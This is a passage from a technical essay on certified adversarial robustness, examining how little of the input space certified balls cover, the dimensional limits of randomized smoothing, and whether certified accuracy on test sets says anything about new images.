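When d is even, the gamma function Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2. For CIFAR-10, the numerator contains π^1536, which is about 10^764, while the denominator is 1,536 factorial, about 10^4229. A ball of radius 1 therefore has a volume of about 10^-3466. Reducing the radius to 0.5 multiplies this by 0.5^3072, or about 10^-925, giving about 10^-4390.

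The factorial eventually outgrows π^(d/2) because it grows by a larger factor at each step, while π^(d/2) always grows by the same factor. Going from d − 2 dimensions to d multiplies the volume by 2πR²/d. With R = 1, this multiplier exceeds 1 only up to d = 6, and at d = 3,072 it is about 1/489.

A ball's share of the cube shrinks as dimensions are added because the squared changes to all the pixel values must sum to no more than R². With more pixel values, each can change less on average. The largest ball that fits inside the unit cube has a radius of 0.5. It fills 79% of a square, 52% of a three-dimensional cube and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically 22.6 apart, so a ball of radius 0.5 around one of them covers almost none of the cube.

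The table gives upper limits on the share of the input space covered, for several kinds of input. The first row shows the effect of having only five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Input | Dimensions | Norm and radius | One ball | 10,000 balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 5 | L∞, 8/255 | 10^-6 | 1% |
| MNIST | 784 | L∞, 0.3 | 10^-174 | 10^-170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L∞, 2/255 | 10^-5543 | 10^-5539 |
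| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L∞, 8/255 | 10^-3694 | 10^-3690 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2, 0.5 | 10^-4390 | 10^-4386 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | L∞, 4/255 | 10^-226,311 | 10^-226,307 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | L2, 1.0 | 10^-296,930 | 10^-296,926 |

### Five inputs and 3,072

Boxes with sides of 16/255 split the range of each input into 16 intervals, so covering a five-input domain takes 16^5 boxes, or 1,048,576. At one second per box, a single processor could check them all in 12 days. Covering the CIFAR-10 input space takes 16^3072 boxes, about 10^3699. Splitting each pixel value into just two halves, dark and bright, still produces about 10^925 boxes, far too many to check.

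Researchers have verified whole regions of a five-input domain for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of the system in the 2017 paper that contains their NP-completeness proof. The prototype used 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

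Katz and colleagues checked whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The verifier proved that the networks they tested never do, and it found counterexamples to some other properties. The proof applies to every combination of inputs in a region that engineers defined by limits on distances, angles and speeds, instead of centring it on a test example.

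The small size of the networks, with 300 ReLUs each, also helped. But a small network would not be enough to make the same approach work for images, because the number of boxes depends on the inputs, not the network.

### Measured volumes

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) measured the volumes that several smoothing methods certify on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs with as many pixels as CIFAR-10's images. The table gives the median volume among correctly classified images.

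| Certified region | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 median volume | SVHN median volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ball, standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10^-4377 | 10^-4280 |
| L∞ ball | 85.4% | 10^-6102 | 10^-6171 |
| Ellipsoid, optimistic baseline | 87.4% | 10^-3881 | 10^-4031 |
| Projection, lower bound | 85.8% | 10^-3175 | 10^-1578 |

These measurements agree with the formulas. A volume of 10^-4377 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 0.505, and 10^-6102 to an L∞ radius of about 1.3/255.

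#### Ellipsoids

Standard smoothing adds noise of the same strength to every pixel value, so the certified region is a ball. If the noise is stronger in some directions, the region stretches in those directions into an ellipsoid. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. If the noise on pixel value i is σᵢ times the standard noise, the certificate covers every change δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/σᵢ has length at most R, the usual radius.

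The ellipsoid's volume is that of the ball of radius R multiplied by all the σᵢ. Doubling the noise on one pixel value and halving it on another doesn't increase the volume unless the classifier's predictions on noisy copies become more consistent, which would increase R. The largest L2 ball inside the ellipsoid has radius R times the smallest σᵢ, so an ellipsoid can have a very large volume and still be a weak certificate against an attacker who picks the worst direction. Hong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

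*ANCER* (2021) adjusts the ellipsoid separately for each image, maximising its volume while requiring it to contain the best L2 ball for that image. A smoothing certificate compares the model's answers at neighbouring inputs and assumes that both use the same noise, so the method stores earlier inputs and their regions to keep its certificates consistent. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the classifier then depends on the order in which images arrive. For their baseline, they removed the memory and treated the noise chosen for each image as if it applied everywhere. The resulting certificates are invalid, but their volumes are an upper limit for ellipsoids adapted to each image in this way, so the baseline is optimistic.

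The ellipsoids' median volume on CIFAR-10 is 496 orders of magnitude larger than that of the L2 balls. Because the input space has 3,072 dimensions, this enormous ratio corresponds to a modest difference in width, with axes about 45% longer on average (geometric mean).

#### Projection

The projection method enlarges the certified region by making the classifier ignore most directions. Suppose a classifier for two-pixel pictures uses only the sum of the two values. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1 then doesn't change its output. If a certificate allows a change of up to 0.1 at right angles to this ignored direction, it covers a strip across the square of possible pictures. Around the picture (0.8, 0.6), the strip fills 17% of the square, while a disc of radius 0.1 fills 3%.

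Pfrommer and colleagues do the same with 450 directions on CIFAR-10. They choose the directions by principal component analysis, which ranks them by how much a set of training images varies along each. The system computes an image's position along the top 450 directions, adds noise to those 450 numbers, rebuilds a slightly blurred image from them and classifies it. Standard smoothing then certifies a ball in the 450-dimensional space. In the full input space, the certified region is a cylinder, which has limited width in those 450 directions and extends to the edge of the cube in the other 2,622.

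The exact volume is hard to calculate because the cylinder cuts through the cube at an angle. Pfrommer and colleagues use a theorem that Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979, that a flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimensions. For k retained directions, this leads to the lower bound

π^(k/2) R^k / Γ(k/2 + 1) × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−k).

The first part is the volume of a ball in k dimensions, so the gamma function depends on 450 instead of 3,072. The second part accounts for the cylinder's length inside the cube. The number t measures how far the slice lies from the centre of the cube. Of all the images with the same 450 numbers as x, one stays closest to mid-grey, and t is that image's largest deviation from mid-grey.

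The true volume may be far larger than 10^-3175. The second part of the bound shrinks as R grows, so the bound is highest at a radius of at most 450/6,144, or about 0.073. Pfrommer and colleagues report certified radii in the projected space similar to those of standard smoothing, which are around 0.5, so the bound leaves out most of the region. A 1989 theorem by Keith Ball implies that a slice of the unit cube with 450 fewer dimensions has a volume of at most 2^225, so with R = 0.5 the cylinder can fill no more than about 10^-389 of the input space.

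All of this gain comes from directions along which images hardly vary. In the 450 retained directions, which account for most of the variation between images, the certified radius is about the same as under standard smoothing. SVHN improves more because its images are easier to compress, so 150 directions are enough.

The extra directions matter for security. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier using only the directions left after the top 620, which together account for 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10. When allowed roughly four times the L∞ radius of a standard attack, this attack succeeded about as often, and people could still easily recognise the altered pictures. Random changes of the same size were much less effective. The projected classifier is provably immune to these attacks because it discards those directions before classifying.

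### Limits on smoothing radii as dimension grows

The share would rise if smoothing could certify much larger balls. Doubling an L2 radius on CIFAR-10 multiplies the ball's volume by 10^925, but a ball needs a radius of 13.4 to have a volume of 1. Since the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), the obvious way to increase it is to add more noise.

Increasing the noise soon destroys the information in the image. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels σ from 0.12 to 3.00. The average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When wrongly classified images were included with a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51, at σ = 0.5, and then fell to 0.32. At σ = 1.00, accuracy was 73% on the best class but only 21% on the worst. They attribute some of this imbalance to smoothing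 shrinking classes whose regions are enclosed by others, because more noisy copies of their images land outside those regions as the noise grows.

#### Three theorems from 2020

Three papers from 2020 prove that the problem gets worse with dimension for the L∞ norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for every pixel value. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes. They show that no certificate based only on these two numbers can exceed an L∞ radius of

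σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels, so it moves the sum by only about σ√d. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the same direction moves the sum by εd. A shift of a few times σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to change the answer. A certificate computed from only p₁ and p₂ can't rule out that the network behaves like this classifier, so its radius has to be small enough to hold for this classifier too.

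With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula gives a ceiling of 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet ceiling is seven times lower because its inputs have 49 times as many values. The usual method, which certifies an L2 ball with Gaussian noise and takes the largest cube inside it, gives 5.4/255 and 0.76/255, so other noise of this kind can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a factor of about three in these settings. Noise drawn uniformly from an interval, with the same σ, does much worse. Even its L2 radius on CIFAR-10 stays below 0.031, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise.

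*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the noise is independent. It bounds how much noise any distribution needs if its guarantee must hold for every possible base classifier. The noise distribution must stay nearly the same when shifted by any change the certificate allows, since otherwise some classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original. For the L∞ norm, this forces the variance on 99% of pixel values to grow in proportion to d. For a radius of 8/255 and a guarantee for every image whose top class leads the next by more than 50 percentage points, the paper's explicit bound requires noise with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.09 per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The Gaussian method would need about 18 on ImageNet.

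*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) gives the most general of the three results. The noise can have any distribution and can vary from one input to another. The only added requirement is a weak accuracy condition that, for any two inputs at least a fixed distance apart, some base classifier can still tell their noisy copies apart. As a fraction of that distance, the certifiable L∞ radius then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and the L2 radius cannot grow with d. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d.

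The L2 result is less discouraging than the L∞ one, but it doesn't improve the share of the input space that certified balls cover. The distance between random points in the cube grows as √d, from 22.6 for CIFAR-10 to 158 for ImageNet, so a constant radius is a shrinking fraction of that distance.

#### Does higher resolution help?

Larger images of the same scene tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues argued that averaging blocks of pixels cancels noise, so σ could in principle grow as √d without making the image harder to classify. That would offset the factor of 1/√d in the L∞ radius.

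Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels. The larger versions had larger certified radii, even in norms where the theory predicts that radii shrink as dimension grows. The effect largely disappeared when they compared ordinary CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level. ImageNet images have more pixels, but telling a thousand classes apart also depends on finer detail. The L2 radius did not rise substantially, so the L∞ radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

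#### Attempts to get round the limits

All three theorems concern certificates that use little information about the base classifier, usually just the probability of its top answer. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that the limits come from this restriction, not from smoothing itself. In high dimensions, the worst classifier with the observed probability can be much worse than the real one. They construct cases where classification is trivial but the certificate guarantees nothing.

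They propose probing the classifier with several kinds of noise during certification while leaving the smoothed classifier unchanged. With enough kinds, the certificate comes as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 models smoothed with uniform noise, nearly half of the correctly classified images showed a sign that a certificate based on one kind of noise was too cautious. But in the general proof, the number of noise distributions needed grows exponentially with dimension. They show that prior knowledge of the decision boundary can greatly reduce this number, though such knowledge is hard to obtain for a trained image network. Yang, Duan and colleagues describe an earlier method that collected more information and was 100 times slower than using the top probability alone.

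Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels, smooth a classifier on each and average the results. If both halves have the same top probability p as the full image, the certified L2 radius is √2 times larger. On CIFAR-10 this would multiply the ball's volume by 10^462. But each classifier receives only half the pixels, so p may fall.

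The L2 radius need not shrink as d grows, even though Xia and colleagues present their method as slowing a 1/√d decline in it. Their bound, taken from a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues, is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise of fixed σ, that ball's radius grows as σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in any dimension. Their graph shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d. Splitting the image improves the bound by a constant factor but doesn't change how it depends on d.

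Choosing σ separately for each image avoids unnecessary noise, but Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show that the usual proof works only if σ varies very little between neighbouring inputs. If the top class has probability 0.999 at a CIFAR-10 image, the image's certified region can't include any input whose σ is more than 4.7% smaller, however close that input is. For ImageNet the margin is 0.6%. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring σ to stay constant throughout each certified region. The model that picks σ is itself certified to make the same choice nearby, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by a relative 17.1%. The classifier's own radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p), so large radii still require an image that remains recognisable under heavy noise.

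Work from 2026 still uses the same formula. The standard bounds in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) depend on the top probability, the noise and the size of the change, regardless of the model's architecture or the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also starts from σΦ⁻¹(p) and tries to estimate it from fewer noisy copies. Using fewer copies lets a user certify more images with the same compute, but each extra image adds only one ball.

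## Whether volume is the right measure of coverage

The tiny volumes in the previous section invite a short argument against certificates:

1. Certifying a test set covers only the balls around its images.
2. Those balls fill almost none of the input space.
3. The inputs that a model meets in use lie outside the balls.
4. The certificates therefore provide no information about the inputs that a model meets in use.

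The small volume of the certified balls doesn't show that new images rarely land in them, because photographs aren't spread evenly across the input space. Whether a new photograph lands in a certified ball depends on the distances between photographs, which researchers can measure. The claim that certificates don't cover new images is also ambiguous, because certificates could support a statistical estimate about new images without proving anything about any one of them.

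The starting point is correct for a test set certified once, before the model is used. A later section covers systems that certify each new image as it arrives. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends research on certificates but accepts that each one is only a local guarantee. Checking selected points can miss inputs between them where the classifier is not robust. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a classifier that is robust at every training point for any radius below 0.0054. At one other input, no radius above zero can be certified, because it lies on a decision boundary. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has such inputs.

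### Almost every region has a tiny volume

A certificate can allow large changes to every input value and still cover a negligible fraction of the input space by volume. For example, a box that lets every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image vary over 90% of its range fills 0.9^3072 of the input space, or about 10^-141.

Photographs fill a tiny share of the input space, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Each row of a CIFAR-10 image can be divided into 16 pairs of neighbouring pixels, which gives 1,536 pairs of values per image across the three colours. Two random values differ by at most a quarter of the range with probability 0.4375, so images in which every pair is that close fill less than 10^-551 of the space. Sharp edges in a photograph break this rule at some pairs. Allowing exceptions at a tenth of the pairs still gives a share below 10^-317, and most of the images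 in that share are noise. A model with a certificate for every possible photograph would therefore have almost no coverage by volume.

A region's volume is the probability that an image with random pixel values lands in it. This can differ enormously from the region's probability mass, which is the probability that an image from the model's actual source lands in it. For a model in use, probability mass is the relevant measure.

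Measuring robustness by volume also gives low scores to classifiers that work well on photographs. Suppose a classifier answers "light" when the average of an image's 3,072 pixel values is above 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. In an image with random pixel values, high and low values nearly cancel, so 99% of such images have an average within 0.0134 of 0.5. So 99% of the input space is within an L∞ distance of about 3.4/255 of the decision boundary. At a radius of 8/255, fewer than one random image in a hundred million could have a certificate. But a photograph with an average brightness of 0.4 has a certified radius of at least 25/255.

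*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that if every possible image counts equally, 99% of the images in what the paper calls an interesting class lie close to an image outside the class. As images get larger, this distance becomes vanishingly small compared with the distance between two random images. The result doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would also apply to how people sort images. This is a good reason to distrust a count over all possible images as a test of classifiers.

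### Certified accuracy as a statistical estimate

A sample can be used to estimate a proportion even if it covers very little of the population, as when pollsters estimate a party's support from 1,000 voters. Mangal and colleagues describe certified accuracy on a test set similarly, as an estimate of a model's accuracy on unseen data when an attacker is present.

Let p be the probability that the model correctly classifies and certifies a new image from the same source as the test images. Let p̂ be the share of n test images for which it does so. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

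P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For 10,000 test images, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the certified accuracy of 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255 puts p between 34.4% and 37.2%. For 500 images, t is about 6 points. Samples of 500 are common for smoothing on ImageNet, where Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically certify only 1% of the validation set to save time. With a sample of that size, the ImageNet smoothing result of 51.2% at L2 radius 1.0 is compatible with any p from 45% to 57%.

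The formula includes the number of images but not the number of pixels or the volume of the balls, so the estimate is as precise in 3,072 dimensions as in five. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on robustness. With smoothing, each certificate has a probability of up to 0.001 of resting on an overestimate, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the uncertainty.

#### What the estimate assumes

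The calculation assumes that the test images are independent random draws from the same source as the images the model will receive in use. Test images from one city's cameras don't give an estimate for another city's, and the next section covers this kind of distribution shift. The estimate also assumes that the attacker alters randomly drawn images. An attacker who can choose the image will pick one that the model gets wrong or can't certify.

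The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. As the first section explained, researchers in certified training commonly tune their settings on the test set, which breaks this condition. If they try 100 settings on the same 10,000 images and report the best, the margin that holds for all 100 at once is 2.0 points instead of 1.4. Even this wider margin is valid only if they choose the 100 settings in advance.

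Overlap between training and test images is a further problem. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 for test images with a duplicate or near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset. They found 286 with a match in the training set and 39 with a match in the test set, together 3.25% of test images. One standard network misclassified none of the images with a match in the training set, but 5.3% of the whole test set. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points. These figures are for ordinary accuracy, but they suggest that the effect of overlap on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 10% of test images had a match and the average rise was 2.73 points.

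#### Why it proves nothing about the next image

Even if every assumption holds, p describes a long run of images, so we can't tell from a p of 36% whether the model is right or robust on a particular new image. Proving either would require using that image's pixel values, which the calculation never does.

The estimate can also miss rare kinds of input. Suppose a model correctly classified and certified all 10,000 test images. The exact 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it fails to do both would still be about 3 in 10,000. A system that processes a million images a day could therefore have 300 such failures daily, and they might all involve one kind of image, such as overturned lorries.

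### How far apart photographs are

Measuring distances between images in standard datasets directly tests whether new inputs fall outside the balls. Yang and colleagues compared each test image with every training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance was 0.220, about seven times the usual radius of 8/255 (0.031). The gap was smallest on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the smallest distance was 0.110 and the radius was the same. The smallest distance was 0.812 on MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, and 0.224 on a subset of ImageNet, with a radius of 0.005.

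Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, also measured L2 distances. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair from different classes was 3.61 apart, while most of the certified radii in the first section are 1.0 or less. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest such pair was 0.90 apart, because different signs share the same shape and much of their design.

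These distances are all between images of different classes, so they don't show whether new images of the same class fall inside the balls. Checking this requires the distance to the nearest image of any class.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. They gave each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image in the L∞ norm, and the label was wrong for 81.77% of test images. (They label this column "accuracy" in their table but treat the figures as error rates in the text.) The nearest training image to each of these mislabelled images belongs to another class, so by the measurements of Yang and colleagues it is at least 0.220 away, which is seven times the usual radius. About four fifths of the test images therefore have no training image of any class closer than that. Park and colleagues also found that two images of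 the same class can differ by the full range of brightness at some pixel, so no useful ball could contain a whole class.

*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a paper on a different problem, reports the mean squared difference between CIFAR-10 images held out from training and their nearest training images of any class. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this corresponds to an L2 distance of about 9.9, roughly 20 times a certified radius of 0.5. Certified balls usually surround the 10,000 test images instead of the 50,000 training images, and with fewer centres, the nearest one would tend to be even further away.

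Near-duplicates are the most likely exceptions. Barz and Denzler sorted the pairs they found into exact duplicates (almost all pixels approximately identical), near-duplicates (from the same camera shot) and very similar pictures of different scenes. They found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, and its near-duplicates differed in ways such as colour shift, translation and scaling. Two images within 8/255 of each other at every pixel value would look like exact duplicates, or at most like a slight colour shift, so such pairs must be rare in CIFAR-10. The search could have missed some, since a neural network ranked the candidates by similarity and one person judged them. Barz and Denzler also cite another team's count of 8% duplicates.

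Images that look alike can also be far apart. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes an attempt to remove images from a training set if they resembled any in a newer CIFAR-10 test set. Some extremely similar images had large L2 distances, so the researchers had to inspect the candidates by eye. A near-duplicate can therefore lie well outside a certified ball.

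On CIFAR-10, then, new photographs almost never fall inside balls of the usual size around old ones. This conclusion comes from measured distances and does not depend on the balls' volume. It may not hold for other image sources, such as a scanner that repeatedly reads the same printed form.

### Balls around a surface of realistic images

A more careful version of the volume argument is limited to images near realistic ones, which excludes random noise. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model realistic images as a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Its dimension k is the number of independent ways an image can change while staying realistic. Their attacker can move any point on this surface by up to ε in any direction. To resist this attacker, a classifier must be correct throughout the tube of all points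 within ε of the surface.

They ask how much of the tube is covered by balls of radius ε around sample points on the surface. Their theorem requires the L2 norm, a surface of finite k-dimensional volume V and a finite number of samples n. The radius ε also must not exceed the distance from the surface to its medial axis, the set of points with two or more nearest points on the surface. This prevents the tube from overlapping itself where the surface bends. Under these conditions, the share of the tube's volume inside the balls is at most

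π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) × ε^k × n / V.

This limit falls to zero as the number of dimensions d grows, with k, ε, n and V fixed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that high accuracy inside the balls does not imply high accuracy in the tube.

Balls can cover an entire surface while filling very little of the tube around it. For example, a flat four-dimensional sheet with sides of length 1 in the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 space can be divided into 16 cells with sides of length 0.5. If a ball of radius 0.5 is centred on each cell, every point on the sheet is within 0.5 of a centre, so the balls cover the entire sheet. But by the formula, they fill at most about four millionths of the tube of radius 0.5 around the sheet.

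The tube is hard to cover because each ball extends less far from the sheet as the distance from its centre grows. At a point on the sheet 0.4 from the nearest centre, a ball of radius 0.5 extends only 0.3 at right angles to the sheet, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where the balls cover only points almost directly above a centre.

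Volume is still a poor measure of protection here. Dividing each side of the sheet into three instead of two gives 81 balls and puts every point on the sheet within 0.33 of a centre. Apart from effects at the sheet's edges, the balls then cover every change of up to 0.37, which is three quarters of the full radius. Yet they fill at most 0.002% of the tube of radius 0.5, which would take at least 3.8 million balls to fill.

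The number of balls needed to cover the surface is a bigger obstacle for real images, because it grows exponentially with k. For a 16-dimensional sheet with sides of length 1, the same kind of grid needs 4^16 balls of radius 0.5, or about 4.3 billion. Photographs probably vary in more than 16 independent ways, and the distance of 9.9 between CIFAR-10 neighbours suggests that the surface is far larger than this sheet.

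A classifier can still be right in the space its certified balls don't cover. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a classifier whose only guarantee is to be right in balls around its training points with one that copies the label of the nearest training point. For two parallel flat sheets, one for each class, they prove that the first classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the second to be right throughout the tube. The nearest-neighbour classifier does better because its regions extend away from the sheets, well beyond any ball. A network might also be right between its certified balls, but the certificates alone can't prove that it is.

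### A language study that measured both quantities

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) measured how many regions around known inputs a verifier could certify and how many new inputs those regions contained. It used two sentence classifiers, one for recognising questions about whether the user was talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?", and one for recognising medical queries. Each system first converted a sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A small network then classified the embedding.

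The researchers put a cube around the embedding of every training sentence in the class to be recognised, which made 3,400 cubes for the robot questions and 989 for the medical queries. They created variants of those sentences by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, repeating or removing words, and making similar edits. For the medical queries, they also used a language model to rewrite whole sentences. They ended up with 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries.

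They also built boxes fitted to each sentence. They embedded several variants of the sentence, rotated the space to make the boxes tighter, and drew the smallest box around the results. The table shows word-level variants for the robot questions and model-written variants for the medical queries. Of the two verifiers, ERAN uses a form of bound propagation, while Marabou searches exactly and so can prove more.

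| Sentences | Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Marabou, best robust training | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | Not reported | Not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Fitted boxes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 97.86% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.09% |
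| Medical queries | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Fitted boxes | 50.09% | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The small cubes were easy to verify but contained very few variants, only 10 of the 11,209 for the medical queries. The larger cubes contained far more, but ERAN could verify none of these cubes for the robot questions. This was partly due to the verifier and the training, since Marabou verified 1.79% of the same cubes for the same network, and 18.46% after the network was trained to be more robust.

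The last column probably overstates coverage of the sentences that users would write. All the variants are edits of the sentences at the centres, most of them as small as a typo. The fitted boxes were built from the same kinds of edit, which favours them further. The column also includes variants inside regions that the verifier could not prove robust.

The study also shows that a region's share of the volume can differ greatly from its share of the probability mass. The larger cubes around the robot questions fill only about 5 × 10^-23 of the smallest box that encloses all the training sentences, yet they contain 38.47% of the variants. Each has 10^30 times the volume of a small cube, but together they contain only about 20 times as many variants as the small cubes. A single box around almost the whole class has more than 10^16 times the total volume of the larger cubes but contains only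 50.91% of the variants, and ERAN could not verify the box.

#### Why embeddings differ from pixels

These percentages can't be carried over to images. Every point in a pixel ball is an image that an attacker who controls the pixels can submit, but most points in an embedding space correspond to no sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Because of it, a certified cube around a sentence may rule out no attack that anyone could carry out, while a certified pixel ball rules out many.

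Text also can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) worked with embeddings of 384 numbers. The largest cubes that ERAN could verify had a half-width of 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart. After reducing the embeddings to 30 numbers, they verified two boxes, one containing six sentences and the other three. The sentences in each box were almost identical, such as "who am i chatting with?" with and without a typo.

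In another respect, embeddings suit certificates better than pixels do. Their training places sentences with similar meanings near each other, so a ball of moderate size can contain many rephrasings. Pixel distance has no such connection with meaning, and the CIFAR-10 measurements show that two pictures of the same kind of object are usually far apart. But embeddings can also place sentences with different meanings close together. In an example from the 2024 study, a language model rephrased a question about whether the user is talking to a human as a question about enjoying conversation. If both questions fall in the same certified cube, the classifier is certain to give them the same answer, although only the first is about the machine's identity. The certificate also starts from the embedding, so it proves nothing about the much larger network that produced the embedding.

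### The form of the argument that survives

The argument is stronger without the claim about volume. A certificate for a test image proves nothing about images outside its ball, and measured distances show that new photographs almost always fall outside every such ball. Certificates for a test set therefore almost never prove anything about the model's answer on a new photograph, whether or not anyone has altered it. They do cover an attack on a certified image, as long as the change stays within the radius.

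The stronger conclusion, that the certificates provide no information about the inputs a model receives in use, is false when the test images are a fair sample of those inputs. In that case, 10,000 images are enough to estimate to within 1.4 points how often the model will correctly classify and certify a new one. To reject that estimate for a particular system, a critic has to show that its inputs differ from the test images, that an attacker can choose which inputs it receives, or that someone tuned the model on the test set, none of which depends on the volume of the balls.

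## How certified balls compare with natural variation

Two photographs of the same object can differ in lighting, viewpoint, weather or focus. Most of these changes are large in the norms that certificates use, so applying one to a test image usually moves the image outside its certified ball.

### The size of ordinary changes

Brightening every pixel by 10% of the brightness range changes an image by 25.5/255 in the L∞ norm, about three times the usual radius of 8/255. In the L2 norm, the same change to a CIFAR-10 image measures 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, or 11 times a certified radius of 0.5. That radius allows a uniform brightness change of only 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.3/255 on ImageNet.

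Small movements can produce even larger changes. If an image contains a vertical edge between a black area and a white one, and the camera moves enough to shift the edge by one pixel, a whole column of pixels turns from black to white. The L∞ size of this change is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people barely notice a one-pixel shift, although for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

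The table compares some ordinary changes with the certified radii from the first section. The edge and the line run the full height of the image.

| Change | L∞ | L2, CIFAR-10 | L2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 10% of the range | 25.5/255 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| Shift a black-white edge by one pixel | 255/255 | 9.8 | 25.9 |
| Blur a white line, one pixel wide, evenly across three pixels | 170/255 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
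| Certified radii in the first section | 2/255 to 8/255 | 0.14 to 1.0 | 0.14 to 1.0 |

Larger balls would not solve the problem. An L∞ radius of 25.5/255 would cover the brightness change, but, as noted earlier, changes of about that size can mislead people. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball large enough to contain the view from a moved camera also contains so many other images that the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove robustness.

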